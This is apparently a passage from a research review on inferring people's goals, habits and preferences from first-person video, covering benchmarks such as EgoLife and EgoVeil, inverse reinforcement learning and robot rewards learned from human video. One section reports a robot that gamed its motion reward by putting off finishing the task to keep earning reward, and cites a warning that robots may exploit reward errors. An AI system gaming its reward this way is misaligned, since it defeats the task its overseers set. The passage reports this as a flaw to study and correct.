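What someone did a moment ago should help to explain what they are doing now. A person who has just poured juice probably means to drink it, and one who has just stacked the plates is probably clearing up. Pan and colleagues tested this by starting the clip earlier, with the same cut at the end:

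| Model | Current step only | With 5 seconds of history | With 15 seconds of history | With the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo | 56.0 | 49.2 | 49.5 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 49.7 | 47.9 | 43.7 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.6 | 43.3 | 41.8 | 42.5 |
| Molmo2-8B | 43.4 | 41.5 | 39.7 | 41.1 |

All four models scored highest without history. Adding fifteen seconds of history lowered the scores of Doubao, Qwen3.5-Plus and Molmo2 by more than chance would explain. Every model did worse with history even on the "why" question, where it should help most.

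Pan and colleagues don't conclude that history is useless, because every version had exactly 16 frames. Adding 15 seconds to a one-second step leaves about one frame for the step itself, where there had been 16. EgoToM's comparisons of short and long clips have the same problem. The losses do follow the number of frames left, which is easy to calculate for evenly spaced frames:

| Length of the step | Frames left for the step | Average change with 15 seconds of history |
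|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 1 or none | −10.5 |
| 1 to 2 seconds | 1 or 2 | −6.5 |
| 2 to 4 seconds | 2 or 3 | 0.0 |
| 4 to 10 seconds | 3 to 6 | −0.7 |

When a step keeps two or more frames, the harm nearly disappears, although there is no benefit either.

Thin sampling can't be the whole explanation. The longer clips still end at the same cut, so the models should still have a picture from very close to it. In the earlier experiment, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 48.0 from that picture alone, well above its 41.8 with 15 seconds of history, so the additional frames themselves seem to do some harm.

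One possible cause is that the model must give the goal of the "current micro-step", but the prompt doesn't mark where that step begins. Given 16 seconds of someone pouring juice, putting the carton away and reaching for the glass, a model could reasonably describe the whole sequence as getting a drink. The reference answer is about the last second, so the judge would mark the model down for giving the goal of the whole sequence. This would lower scores most on the shortest steps, where earlier actions take up nearly all of the clip.

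Pan and colleagues suggest keeping all the frames of the current step and supplying the history separately, which would deal with both problems. They also want to include steps whose own frames are deliberately ambiguous. Many steps in the present set may be answerable without history, so even a model that uses history well might gain little from it.

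## EgoLife: habits and personal preferences over a week of recording

A clip of someone making tea may reveal their goal, but not whether they prefer tea to coffee. Inferring a preference requires seeing the same person choose repeatedly, ideally in different circumstances. WAGIBench's personal histories contain at most five short episodes, all acted from scripts. *EgoLife* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) went much further, recording six people who lived together for a week.

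### Seven days in a shared house

The volunteers stayed in a rented house that the researchers had fitted with 15 fixed cameras and two radar devices. Each wore Project Aria glasses for about eight hours a day, which left an average of 44 hours of usable video per person. Their one task for the week was to organise an Earth Day party for the sixth day. They shopped, cooked, rehearsed a dance and made decorations, then spent the last day cleaning up.

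The researchers also influenced the week in smaller ways. If someone spent a long time lying down and watching TikTok, the researchers gently prompted them to do something more meaningful. Every three hours, the researchers also collected the glasses for about an hour to copy the data, while participants stayed in their rooms and rested or did minor tasks. The recordings therefore understate how much time people spent idle.

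Annotators narrated the videos, and GPT-4o expanded the narrations into captions and drafted about 100,000 questions per participant. The annotators chose and refined 500 for each person and wrote the incorrect answers. The benchmark, EgoLifeQA, has 3,000 questions with four options each. Each question is set at a specific time in the week, and a model may use only what happened before that time. Two thirds of the questions require looking back more than two hours.

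Yang and colleagues tested models on the 500 questions about one participant, Jake. The number of questions of each type comes from *PREP* (2026), a later system tested on the same set.

| Type | Published example, shortened | Questions | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | EgoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityLog (objects) | What did we pay for one yogurt? | 125 | 36.0% | 34.4% | 39.2% |
| EventRecall (past events) | What was the first song mentioned after we planned to dance? | 126 | 37.3% | 42.1% | 36.5% |
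| HabitInsight (personal habits) | What do I usually do while drinking coffee? | 61 | 45.9% | 29.5% | 31.1% |
| RelationMap (other people) | Who else usually joins us playing guitar? | 125 | 30.4% | 30.4% | 33.6% |
| TaskMaster (things to do) | Which items that we discussed have I not bought yet? | 63 | 34.9% | 44.4% | 39.7% |

Guessing would score 25%. The researchers trained their own model, EgoGPT, partly on the first day's video so that it could recognise the participants. As a result, if someone wore a blue shirt that day, the model could later mistake another person in blue for them. A system that makes this error could attribute one person's habits to another.

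Each of these models captioned the video in 30-second clips rather than processing the whole week at once, and a language model summarised the captions by hour and by day. A search program called EgoRAG used the summaries to find the likely time and passed on the three most relevant clips, and GPT-4o gave the final answer. This method suits a question about the price of yogurt better than one about a habit, which may depend on more than three occasions.

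The average score rose from 36.0% to 45.5% with captions that people had checked. Those captions had an advantage, though, because GPT-4o had drafted the questions from them.

### Three coffees out of five

The correct answer to the coffee question is "doing craftwork". By noon on the fourth day, the wearer had drunk coffee five times, three of those times while doing crafts. Anyone can check this kind of reference answer by counting, so it is more reliable than most of the reference goals in earlier sections.

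It is much less clear that the count shows a habit. Two of the three moments that Yang and colleagues list as evidence are twelve minutes apart on the same morning, so they could involve the same cup. All three fall on mornings when participants were making decorations for the party, and anyone drinking coffee then would probably have done so while doing crafts. One of the wrong options is "scrolling through TikTok", which the researchers had discouraged. The answer is correct for the week but is poor evidence of what this person does while drinking coffee at home.

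### EgoSelf: from clips to a graph of interactions

*EgoSelf* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) proposed a memory better suited to repeated behaviour. The system turns the clips into events, each with a description, the objects involved, any speech, the place and the time. Every object and person also gets its own entry, linked to all the events in which it appears, so the memory forms a graph. To answer a question about coffee, the system can start from the entry for coffee and follow its links to all five occasions, even if they are days apart. Other links connect events that follow one another, cause one another or belong to the same activity.

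To answer a question, the system finds the entries whose text is most similar to the question. It keeps only the events linked to a relevant object or person, then adds neighbouring events for context. It also builds a profile of the wearer by grouping similar actions, discarding the rare ones, and having a language model summarise the rest as habits and preferences.

The third component is training in prediction. A language model chooses where to split a chain of events, and EgoSelf learns to predict a summary of the later events from the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues call this habit learning, but they don't report how accurate the predictions are. They measure only how well the system retrieves relevant clips and answers EgoLifeQA questions. Some of the predictions may not require knowledge of the person, since almost anyone who lays out paper and glue will go on to make something.

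The next table compares EgoSelf with the best score Yang and colleagues reported for each question type. It also includes a result from *Keep It Simple* (2026) for the retrieval system Video-RAG with GPT-5. The last row weights all 500 questions equally, so EgoSelf's score there is slightly below its published average of 40.6%.

| Type | Best score in *EgoLife* | EgoSelf | Video-RAG with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
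| EntityLog | 39.2% | 38.4% | 49.6% |
| EventRecall | 42.1% | 42.9% | 56.3% |
| HabitInsight | 45.9% | 44.3% | 67.2% |
| RelationMap | 33.6% | 36.0% | 55.2% |
| TaskMaster | 44.4% | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| All questions | 36.2% | 40.0% | 55.4% |

EgoSelf scored higher overall than the four models Wang and colleagues compared it with, including Gemini 1.5 Pro. But on habits, its main subject, EgoSelf answered 27 of the 61 questions correctly and Gemini answered 28. With so few questions, each score has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Video-RAG's 41 correct answers are a clearer improvement, but its much newer language model may explain more of the gain than the way it organises memories.

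Wang and colleagues report no ablation, so we cannot tell whether the graph, the profile or the prediction training caused the improvement. Their closest evidence compares results by how far back a question required looking. EgoSelf beat EgoGPT with EgoRAG by 3.4 points on questions requiring more than a day of history, and by 4.1 points on those requiring less than two hours. If the profile of long-term habits were responsible, we would expect a larger gain on the questions requiring more history.

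Other results also suggest that elaborate memory methods do little better than simple search. *HABIT-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can infer habits from scattered evidence in their records. The best of eight memory methods scored 33.6%, ordinary retrieval scored 33.2%, and the same model scored 42.0% when given the full record. However, *EgoCITE* (2026) reports that accuracy on EgoLifeQA fell as the recording grew from one day to seven, by 11.9% for a GPT-5.4 agent and by 4.8% for EgoCITE's own system.

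### Do models use personal evidence when they have it?

A system can get a question about a habit wrong because it didn't find the evidence or because it found the evidence and didn't use it. *Personal Visual Context Learning in Large Multimodal Models* (Xue, Baid and colleagues, May 2026) isolates the second problem by giving models the relevant pictures or clips directly. Its benchmark has 2,255 questions from three datasets, including EgoLife. In the two behaviour tasks, which use cooking videos, a model sees how a person normally carries out a procedure, then has to spot a mistake in a new video or answer a question about what that person did differently.

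Gemini 3 Flash was the strongest of the three models in the main results:

| Task | Guessing | No personal evidence | One picture or clip | All pictures or clips | All, as text descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a person | 50% | 55.8% | 67.5% | 88.0% | 81.8% |
| Recognise the wearer's object | 50% | 49.3% | 82.2% | 82.5% | 82.4% |
| Spot a mistake | 50% | 57.8% | 68.9% | 67.0% | 54.6% |
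| Compare with the person's usual way | 25% | 37.8% | 48.0% | 61.2% | 49.0% |
| Recognise the camera wearer | 50% | 49.5% | 52.0% | 55.7% | 55.3% |

Xue and colleagues emphasise that text descriptions often worked as well as the pictures, and that more examples often didn't help. Both findings hold across the models they tested, but Gemini's results on the behaviour tasks are more encouraging. Video beat text by about 12 points on both tasks, and additional clips helped considerably with comparisons to the person's usual way of doing things. Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model, was no better than guessing on those comparisons, scoring 22.4% when given all the clips.

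In the last task, a model must decide whether a new clip shows the same wearer as the earlier ones, and even Gemini barely beat chance. It could recognise a face or a bottle but struggled to combine someone's hands, belongings and manner of moving to identify a particular person. A model of individual preferences would need to combine cues in a similar way, without a face to rely on.

### EgoVeil: preferences that the wearers stated themselves

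*EgoVeil* (Wang and Zhang, November 2026) asked people what they wanted, whereas the studies above infer what is typical of a person. Ten people wore Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses in their daily lives and recorded an average of 37 one-minute clips each. Software selected about 56 distinct frames per clip and divided them into regions. Participants then marked every region they would want hidden before an AI assistant or anyone else saw the video, and explained why.

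Their answers differed in ways that a list of sensitive objects would not capture. Three participants wanted to hide the shipping labels on parcels, while two thought unopened parcels were fine to show. Most ordinary computer desktops were acceptable, but one person hid a desktop because it showed a favourite cartoon character.

To predict these choices, EgoVeil first has a vision-language model describe each region without judging whether it is private. The system retrieves up to three similar decisions that the same wearer made earlier. A language model then gives one score, r, to hiding the region and another to showing it. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to learn from choices between two options, the scores determine a probability:

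P(hide) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(hide) − r(show)))

If hiding scores 2.0 and showing scores 0.5, the probability of hiding is about 0.82. Training adjusts the scores so that the choices people made become more probable. Wang and Zhang trained the model on nine participants and tested it on the tenth participant's clips, in order.

| Version | Private regions it hid | Hidden regions that were private | Balanced accuracy |
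|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no personal history | 60.2% | 15.7% | 74.6% |
| Trained on the other nine people | 61.6% | 16.0% | 76.2% |
| Personal history only | 74.0% | 24.3% | 85.2% |
| Both | 84.4% | 58.0% | 91.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for regions the wearer wanted hidden and one for all the others. Learning from other people made little difference on its own, but using the wearer's earlier decisions added more than ten points. Even so, on average, about four in ten of the regions the full system hid were ones the wearer would have left visible.

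To find out how many examples the system needs from each person, Wang and Zhang divided each person's clips into five groups and always tested on the last. Balanced accuracy rose from 56.6% with no history to 95.8% with all four earlier groups, or about 29 clips. Accuracy was still improving when the fourth group was added, so the study doesn't establish how much history is enough. Wang and Zhang also measured history in clips rather than decisions, and 29 clips contain about 1,600 selected frames, far more than most people would be willing to review.

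The system can reduce this work by asking only when its two scores are close. In a simulation, it asked about the 5% of decisions with the closest scores. Of these, 39.6% would otherwise have been wrong, compared with 15.9% of decisions picked at random.

EgoVeil predicts preferences well, but it learns them from explicit choices and extends them to similar cases, rather than inferring them from behaviour. The study doesn't show that a model could work out the same preferences by watching the participants.

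### A habit is not yet a preference

A habit is something a person does regularly in similar circumstances, and researchers often treat it as a preference. EgoSelf's profile, for example, turns frequent actions into descriptions of preferences. *EgoMemReason* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder set of questions about the EgoLife recordings, on which the best of 17 systems scored 39.6%. It includes questions about where a person usually does something, such as use their phone, and calls the answer a "spatial preference". But someone may always use their phone in one corner because the charger is there, not because they prefer that spot.

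People's habits can differ greatly from their preferences. In EgoVeil, one participant wanted to hide their shaking legs, and another wanted to hide their hands while cracking their knuckles, because they considered these bad habits. A profile based on how often people do things could easily list both habits as preferences.

Someone who drinks instant coffee every morning may like it best, or may prefer fresh coffee but lack the time or money for it. If both kinds of person would drink instant on 95% of working mornings, another month of recordings of those mornings would not help to tell them apart, and an observer who starts at 50:50 would stay there. Now suppose a colleague offers a choice of the two, both free and ready to drink. If people who prefer instant choose it 80% of the time and people who prefer fresh choose instant 20% of the time, seeing this person choose instant once raises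 the probability that they prefer it from 50% to 80%.

The most useful recordings are therefore the ones in which circumstances change:

| Change | What to look for | Why it may not settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh coffee becomes cheaper | Whether the person switches | They may still lack the time to make it |
| A morning with no rush | Whether they make fresh coffee | They may make instant out of routine |
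| The instant coffee runs out | Whether they go back to it afterwards | Fresh coffee may cost too much to continue |
| Someone asks them | Which they would choose, and why | They may misjudge their own reasons |

Asking people takes the least effort of these methods and works best alongside the others. If someone says they prefer fresh coffee and also drinks it whenever it is free, there is little reason to doubt them.

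EgoLife contains some changes of this kind, but its questions don't use them. In the yogurt example, the yogurt was on sale at 19.9 yuan for six cups. Buying it at that price is weaker evidence that the buyer likes yogurt than buying it at full price. A test could compare the two, but the benchmark's question is only about the price.

### Six people, one house and one party

The EgoLife participants shared meals, shopping trips and a timetable, so many of their choices were group decisions. If six people eat hotpot together, the video doesn't show which of them would have chosen it alone. The project also paid for meals, so the participants' own budgets didn't limit what they bought the way they would at home. A model trained on this week could learn a lot about preparing a party but little about how each person normally lives.

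The scores have an even narrower basis, since the 500 questions that researchers commonly use are only about Jake. A system might do well on them and fail on someone with a less regular routine. One of the six volunteers also later managed the annotation, including the questions. That person may have had useful first-hand knowledge of the week but wasn't an independent annotator.

The participants knew they were being recorded, and there is no unrecorded week for comparison. EgoVeil gives some reason to expect that recording changed their behavior, because EgoVeil's participants cared how their footage would make them look. Someone who would hide their knuckle cracking in a recording might also try not to do it while wearing the glasses. People may relax after a few days, but a week is short, and the EgoLife researchers were nearby and intervened when someone did too little. Recordings from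 people's own homes over several months, with occasional questions about why they chose one thing over another, would be much better evidence of their preferences.

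## DARKO and later systems: learning rewards from first-person video

A profile of someone's habits lists what they often do, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to explain that behaviour with a reward function. DARKO (2016) learned a reward function from head-worn camera video, and robotics researchers now learn rewards from the first-person video datasets Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS. In each case the reward measures something narrower than what the person wants.

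### How inverse reinforcement learning works

Gleave and Toyer (2022) define the standard terms in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A state is the situation at one moment, such as standing in the hall with a mug. An action is something the person can do there. Transitions specify which state is likely to follow each action, and the reward function assigns each step a number. A policy is the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy that collects as much of a known reward as possible, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from observed behavior.

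Like Baker and colleagues' model of goal inference, the method has to allow for mistakes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that people take better paths with higher probability. When each action has a predictable result, their formula is

P(path) = exp(reward of the path) / Z

The reward of a path is the total over its steps. Dividing by Z, the sum of exp(reward) over every possible path, makes the probabilities add up to one. Each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

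Suppose a person is standing in a corridor, three steps from the kitchen on the left and three steps from the bedroom on the right. Each step has a reward of −1. To keep the sums short, suppose there are only two ways to reach the kitchen:

| Path to the kitchen | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight there (3 steps) | −3 | 0.050 | 0.88 |
| One step towards the bedroom, then back (5 steps) | −5 | 0.007 | 0.12 |

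The paths to the bedroom mirror these, so a first step to the left has a probability of 0.88 if the person wants the kitchen and 0.12 if they want the bedroom. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule now gives a probability of 0.88 that they want the kitchen.

That calculation assumed we knew the penalty for each step, but we can also learn it from the person's behavior. Suppose we watch ten trips to the kitchen, and the person goes straight there on seven of them. A penalty of 0.42 per step makes those ten trips most probable, because the straight path is then 7/3 times as likely as the other. With this penalty, the model's average trip is 3.6 steps long, the same as the person's. The general procedure also matches averages. Researchers describe each path by its features, such as its length or the objects carried, and give each feature a weight. They raise the weights of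 features that are more common in the person's paths than in the model's, and lower the others, until the averages match.

A penalty of 0.42 for walking might mean that the person hardly minds it, or that they dislike it but are absent-minded. Gleave and Toyer point out that many different rewards fit the same behaviour, a problem discussed in the next section.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. The model learned which kinds of road and turn the drivers preferred. Given the start and end of a new trip, its predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the real one on average, compared with 72% for the route expected to be fastest. It could also infer a destination from the first part of a trip. The learned preferences reveal something about how these drivers like to travel, but their destinations reveal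 very little about what they want, because taxi drivers mostly go where their passengers ask.

### How DARKO builds its model from video

Ziebart and colleagues started with a road map. Rhinehart and Kitani (2016), in *First-Person Activity Forecasting with Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave DARKO no map of the building and no list of the places that mattered to the wearer. The system builds both as the video arrives:

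1. **Position.** Mapping software estimates the wearer's location in three dimensions from the movement of the camera.
2. **Objects.** An image classifier detects when the wearer picks up or puts down one of a fixed set of objects. The state records what they are holding, where they are, and the kind of place where they last stopped.
3. **Transitions.** DARKO keeps a table of which state followed each action.
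4. **Goals.** When the camera slows enough, DARKO adds the current state to its list of goals. The stretch since the previous stop becomes one completed episode.
5. **Reward.** After each episode, DARKO adjusts the weights on position, held objects, the last stopping place, and the acts of picking up and putting down.

Picking up a mug changes the state but does not count as reaching a goal. Rhinehart and Kitani also tried adding a goal whenever a scene classifier was confident about the type of room for 20 frames in a row, but detecting stops was more accurate in four of the five places they tested.

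A goal in DARKO is therefore a place where the wearer stopped. This leaves out much of what a goal usually means, since someone who goes to the kitchen to make tea has not achieved their goal when they stop there. DARKO can also wrongly identify a pause as a goal, such as when the wearer stops in the hall to read a message.

While the wearer is moving, DARKO computes a probability for each known goal g:

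P(g | path so far) ∝ P(g) × exp(V_now(g) − V_start(g))

V(g) is roughly the total reward the person would collect on the way to g, so it rises as they make progress. In the corridor, one step left raises the kitchen's value from −3 to −2 and lowers the bedroom's from −3 to −4. The two factors are exp(1) and exp(−1), or 2.72 and 0.37, which again gives the kitchen a probability of 0.88. A second step left raises that probability to 0.98.

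The objects people handle can be as useful as the direction they walk for predicting where they are going. In one of the recorded homes, DARKO assigned the bedroom and the kitchen about equal probability until the camera wearer picked up a mug, then assigned the kitchen a much higher probability.

### How well DARKO forecasts

The recordings come from two homes, two offices and a laboratory. In each, a person wearing a hat-mounted camera recorded three or four sequences, each representing a full day. Participants helped write the scripts they followed, which included directions such as getting a snack and a plate from the kitchen and eating at the dining table. Rhinehart and Kitani count more than 15 days of behaviour, but the recordings contain only about 200 trips, averaging 21.4 seconds each. That is around 70 minutes in total, or less than five minutes per "day".

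The DARKO paper compares DARKO with logistic regression, a recurrent neural network and a method designed to detect events early. These other methods used the same positions and discovered goals as DARKO. The score is the average probability that a method gave to the correct goal. With automatic detection, spreading the probability evenly over the known goals would score between 0.10 and 0.23.

| Place | Best rival, automatic detection | DARKO, automatic detection | Best rival, hand labels | DARKO, hand labels |
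|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home 1 | 0.458 | 0.524 | 0.648 | 0.851 |
| Home 2 | 0.299 | 0.378 | 0.563 | 0.683 |
| Office 1 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.650 | 0.700 |
| Office 2 | 0.382 | 0.392 | 0.657 | 0.666 |
| Laboratory | 0.455 | 0.473 | 0.774 | 0.880 |

DARKO scored highest in every environment, although its lead in the second office was negligible. Replacing the detected goals and actions with hand labels raised its average from 0.49 to 0.76, a gain larger than its lead over any rival. The main obstacle in 2016 was evidently recognizing what the wearer was doing, which today's vision models would do much better.

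Most of DARKO's forecasting ability came from location. With hand labels and a reward based only on position, it averaged 0.68. Adding held objects and the last stopping place to the reward did not improve the average, but also adding the actions of picking up and putting down raised it to 0.76. Rhinehart and Kitani did not test how well people could make the same forecasts.

### What "no-regret" means

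Rhinehart and Kitani prove that DARKO is a "no-regret" learner, a technical term that has nothing to do with whether the wearer is happy with the result. After each episode, they calculate a loss, which is high if the model gave the wearer's actions a low probability. Regret is DARKO's total loss minus the total loss of the best single set of weights, chosen with hindsight after all the episodes. They show that after t episodes it is at most

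2B√(2td)

where d is the number of features and B is a limit on the size of the weights. Dividing by t gives the average regret per episode, which is at most 2B√(2d/t). This limit halves whenever the number of episodes quadruples, so in the long run DARKO predicts actions about as well as the best fixed reward of the same form.

The limit is loose for a small dataset. The first home has at least 37 features, so if B were 1, the limit after 40 episodes would be about 2.7. At that limit, the best fixed reward could give the wearer's actions a typical probability 15 times as high as DARKO did. In the recordings, the average regret fell towards zero, so DARKO probably did better than the proof guarantees.

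Even zero regret would not guarantee accurate forecasts. If the features omit something important, such as the time of day, the best fixed reward may predict badly, and DARKO will match it. Regret is also measured against a single reward for the whole period, so the guarantee does not ensure that DARKO adjusts quickly when someone changes jobs or has a baby. Finally, regret depends only on the probability of actions, so a reward that predicts every trip to the kitchen has no regret whether the person went there for pleasure or to take medicine.

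DARKO revises its goal probabilities at every step but changes the reward only when an episode ends. *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) removes this delay by updating the reward after every action, using the current policy to predict the rest of the path. Because part of one path provides very little data, the method also keeps the reward close to a starting point learned from related tasks. Although the reward is updated sooner, it is still fitted to the person's actions.

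### What DARKO's reward represents

DARKO's weights summarise where one person goes and what they fetch on the way. A high weight on picking up the mug means the person does this more often than the model would predict without that weight. The weight does not show whether they love tea or are collecting mugs for the dishwasher.

When DARKO computes its policy, it normally gives every discovered goal the same final value, zero, so the reward doesn't rank the person's goals. The kitchen and the bathroom are equally good places to end up, and the learned weights mostly distinguish the ways of getting there. Rhinehart and Kitani tried lower values for some goals, but only to reflect doubt about whether the detector had found real ones.

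The weights learned from these recordings also reflect the script that participants followed. As in WAGIBench, participants may have acted differently on cue than they would have on an ordinary day.

### Rewards for robots: Rank2Reward

Roboticists want a reward for a different purpose, which is to score each attempt by a robot that learns by trial and error. Writing a good reward by hand is hard, but human video could supply one. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey from November, separates estimates of progress, which track how much of a task is complete, from rewards, which guide the robot's learning, though neither has to describe the person in the video.

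The earlier system *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to put the frames of a video in order. The model scores each frame and uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as EgoVeil to turn two scores into the probability that one frame ranks above the other. The later frame always counts as the "preferred" one, so these preferences don't reflect anyone's choices, whereas those in EgoVeil came from choices the wearer made.

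The scores rise over the course of a successful video, so a robot can use them to judge whether it is making progress. Yang and colleagues assume that every demonstration progresses steadily. Everyday video often breaks this assumption, for example when someone lifts a kettle to check the water and puts it back. The frames before and after look the same, but the model has to rank the later one higher.

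Scores learned only from successful videos can also be far too high in situations that the videos never show. Yang and colleagues therefore added a classifier that favours states resembling the demonstrations. Using both the ranking and the classifier, a real robot arm learned all six test tasks, including opening a drawer and sweeping objects off a table. A method that used a classifier without the ranking failed at three of them and left 60% of the objects unswept.

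They also trained the reward on 20,000 Ego4D clips. In four examples, the reward generally rose as the clip approached its final frame, but not when they substituted another clip's final frame. They did not train a robot with this version, and they list the difference between human hands and robot arms as an unsolved problem.

### Verghese and Atkeson: rewarding the right movement

Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, tried to get around both problems, the pauses and the change of body, by looking at how objects move. To teach a robot to open a microwave, they proceed as follows:

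1. They collect clips labelled with that task from Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS.
2. Software finds the microwave in each clip and tracks a grid of points across the picture. Subtracting the average movement of the background removes most of the camera's own motion.
3. A model learns to predict where each point will be in the next frame. It receives the image, the points' current positions and the fraction of the clip that has passed.
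4. The robot makes an attempt while a fixed camera records it. The software tracks points on the robot's microwave and compares their movement with the model's predictions.

The reward for each step is, in effect, an average over the points:

reward = average of max(cos(angle between predicted and observed movement), 0)

A point that moves in exactly the predicted direction contributes 1, a point that is 60 degrees off contributes 0.5, and a point that moves sideways or backwards contributes nothing. The distance it moves doesn't matter. The comparison leaves out the robot's arm, so the robot can pull the door differently than a person would, as long as the door moves the same way.

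Verghese and Atkeson call the predictions the demonstrators' preferences, and explain the term as "how objects tend to move at each step in the task". This describes typical movement and doesn't compare things a person might want.

The robot first learns a policy by imitating ten demonstrations that a person gave by remote control. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward to make small corrections to that policy over 100 attempts, which take 60 to 90 minutes.

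### Results in simulation and on a real robot

The main comparison was with VIP, a model trained on Ego4D that scores an image by its distance from an image of the finished task. During training, the number of frames left in a video serves as a measure of how much of the task remains. In a simulated kitchen, the two rewards worked about equally well for opening a cabinet. On the microwave task, the motion reward was clearly better and came close to a hand-written reward that used the objects' exact positions.

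On a real robot, Verghese and Atkeson trained each system three times per task and tested every result on 20 attempts:

| Task | Imitation only | With VIP | With motion reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45.0% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Fold a cloth | 45.0% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| Wipe a counter | 40.0% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

The advantage over VIP is large, but the comparison is not quite equal, because Verghese and Atkeson trained a separate motion model for each task while VIP is a single general model. The improvement over imitation is less certain. The imitation scores appear to come from 20 attempts each, and the three microwave runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 points. The 17-point gain at wiping could easily be due to chance.

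The failures explain much of the difference. In one attempt, the robot missed the microwave's handle but pulled its arm back anyway. The door didn't move, so the motion reward was zero. VIP still gave the attempt some reward because it looked much like a successful one. In a cloth-folding run, the robot learned from VIP to skip the first corner and move its gripper straight to its final position, which left the cloth flat.

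The motion reward also had a flaw, which at first led the robot to avoid finishing the task. Completing the task ended the attempt and stopped the rewards, so the robot kept moving the object around instead. For example, if each step earns 0.8 and we ignore the discount on later rewards, finishing in 20 steps earns 16, while moving the door around for 50 steps earns 40. Verghese and Atkeson fixed this by subtracting one from every reward. Each step then earns −0.2, so the totals become −4 and −10, and finishing early is better.

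The fix works, but the researchers had to supply it. People open a microwave to take something out or put something in. The video model had learned the movement of the door, and maximising that movement led to something no one in the videos was trying to do. Wang and colleagues also warn more generally that a robot rewarded for matching human video can match the motion and still fail at the task, and that it may learn to exploit errors in its reward. They recommend testing such rewards on failed attempts and on recoveries from mistakes.

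The motion reward also depends on time more than one would expect from the argument for it. It improves on VIP in that a pause in one video no longer lowers the value of everything before it. But the model still takes the fraction of the clip that has passed as an input, so long hesitations can shift the movement it predicts at a given point.

### A task's reward and a person's preferences

A robot may learn to open a microwave from clips of people heating milk, cleaning the inside and looking for leftovers. Pooling these clips is sensible because the door opens the same way in all of them, but it discards people's reasons for opening it. The robot can succeed without knowing those reasons because a person has already chosen and named the task.

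A household robot would also have to work out whether to open the microwave at all, and whether the person would mind if it did. A reward for opening microwaves doesn't help with either question, even if the robot opens them every time. Rank2Reward has the same limit, since its score measures progress in sweeping the table but not whether anyone wanted it swept. DARKO comes closer because it follows one person and could learn that they usually go to the kitchen with a mug, but it could not determine whether they would be glad to have tea made for them.

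Researchers could make the robot rewards more personal by training them on one person's videos. A robot might then learn, usefully, that this person folds a cloth into a triangle while someone else folds it into a rectangle. The fold may well reflect a preference, but it may also reflect the size of the drawer. As with instant and fresh coffee, researchers would have to see what the person chooses without that constraint. Neither Rhinehart and Kitani nor the two robotics teams ran this kind of test. Rhinehart and Kitani measured whether the wearer arrived where the model predicted, and the robotics teams measured whether the robot finished the job.

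## Why correct predictions of behaviour do not settle what a person prefers

DARKO could forecast that someone would take a mug to the kitchen without representing why they wanted to. This hardly matters for forecasting, but it matters much more for a proposal by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He wants machines to start out uncertain about what people value and to learn it from what people do, and inverse reinforcement learning is one way to do this. The machines he has in mind would eventually be far more capable than people, so a mistake about human values could do great harm.

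In 2017 the machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans argued that video is a difficult source for inferring preferences, even though it is plentiful and nobody has to label it with rewards. They consider inverse reinforcement learning promising overall, but they worry that training usually scores a model only on how well it predicts actions, while the values behind those actions never appear in the data. A model with wrong assumptions about the person can predict well and still get the values wrong, and nothing in the training will correct it.

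### Frames do not come divided into states and actions

The standard methods start from a record of the person's states and actions, and a model of how those actions change the world. When an expert parks a car, sensors can record the steering and braking, and a simulator can model how the car responds. With video of everyday life, someone has to infer both the record and the model from the images. Steinhardt and Evans use the example of a film of two pilots in a cockpit. The frames show only part of the situation and often jump forward in time, and an important action can be as slight as a nod or a nudge of the controls.

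Part of this objection has weakened since 2017, because models have become much better at recognising actions. The best HD-EPIC system described earlier picks the right description of an action about 77% of the time. But better recognition doesn't address the rest of the objection. Suppose one of the pilots is attacked and hits back by reflex. Whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values depends on what went on in the pilot's mind just before it. An action classifier that outputs "hit person" treats the blow like any other choice. The learning algorithm can't correct this assumption, because it has no data on the pilot's mental process either.

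The algorithm also needs information about which actions were possible. Someone with a bad shoulder may never use the glasses on the top shelf. If the model treats that shelf as within reach, it will infer that the person dislikes those glasses.

### Telling an accident from a deliberate act

A less philosophical version of the pilot problem is whether a model can tell that someone didn't mean to do something. To test this, Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019), in *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, collected 20,338 clips, more than 50 hours in all, from YouTube compilations of mishaps. The clips, filmed by amateurs, show people falling off rafts and walking into barriers. For about 14,000 of them, three online workers per clip marked when the action started to go wrong, and their answers typically varied by about half a second.

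In the dataset's three tests, a model has to classify one-second clips as deliberate, accidental or in transition between the two, find the moment of transition, and predict whether things will have gone wrong 1.5 seconds later. The strongest of the original networks had first trained on a large collection of labelled actions. Epstein and colleagues also trained one to guess the playback speed of unlabelled video, reasoning that speed is a clue to intention. For example, sitting down can seem deliberate when it is slow but look like a fall when it is sudden.

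Later systems relied more on such clues. Duka, Kukleva and Schiele (2022), in *Leveraging Self-Supervised Training for Unintentional Action Recognition*, sped up, reversed or shuffled parts of videos and trained a network to identify the alteration. Their system also used the fact that a deliberate action usually precedes the accident in these videos.

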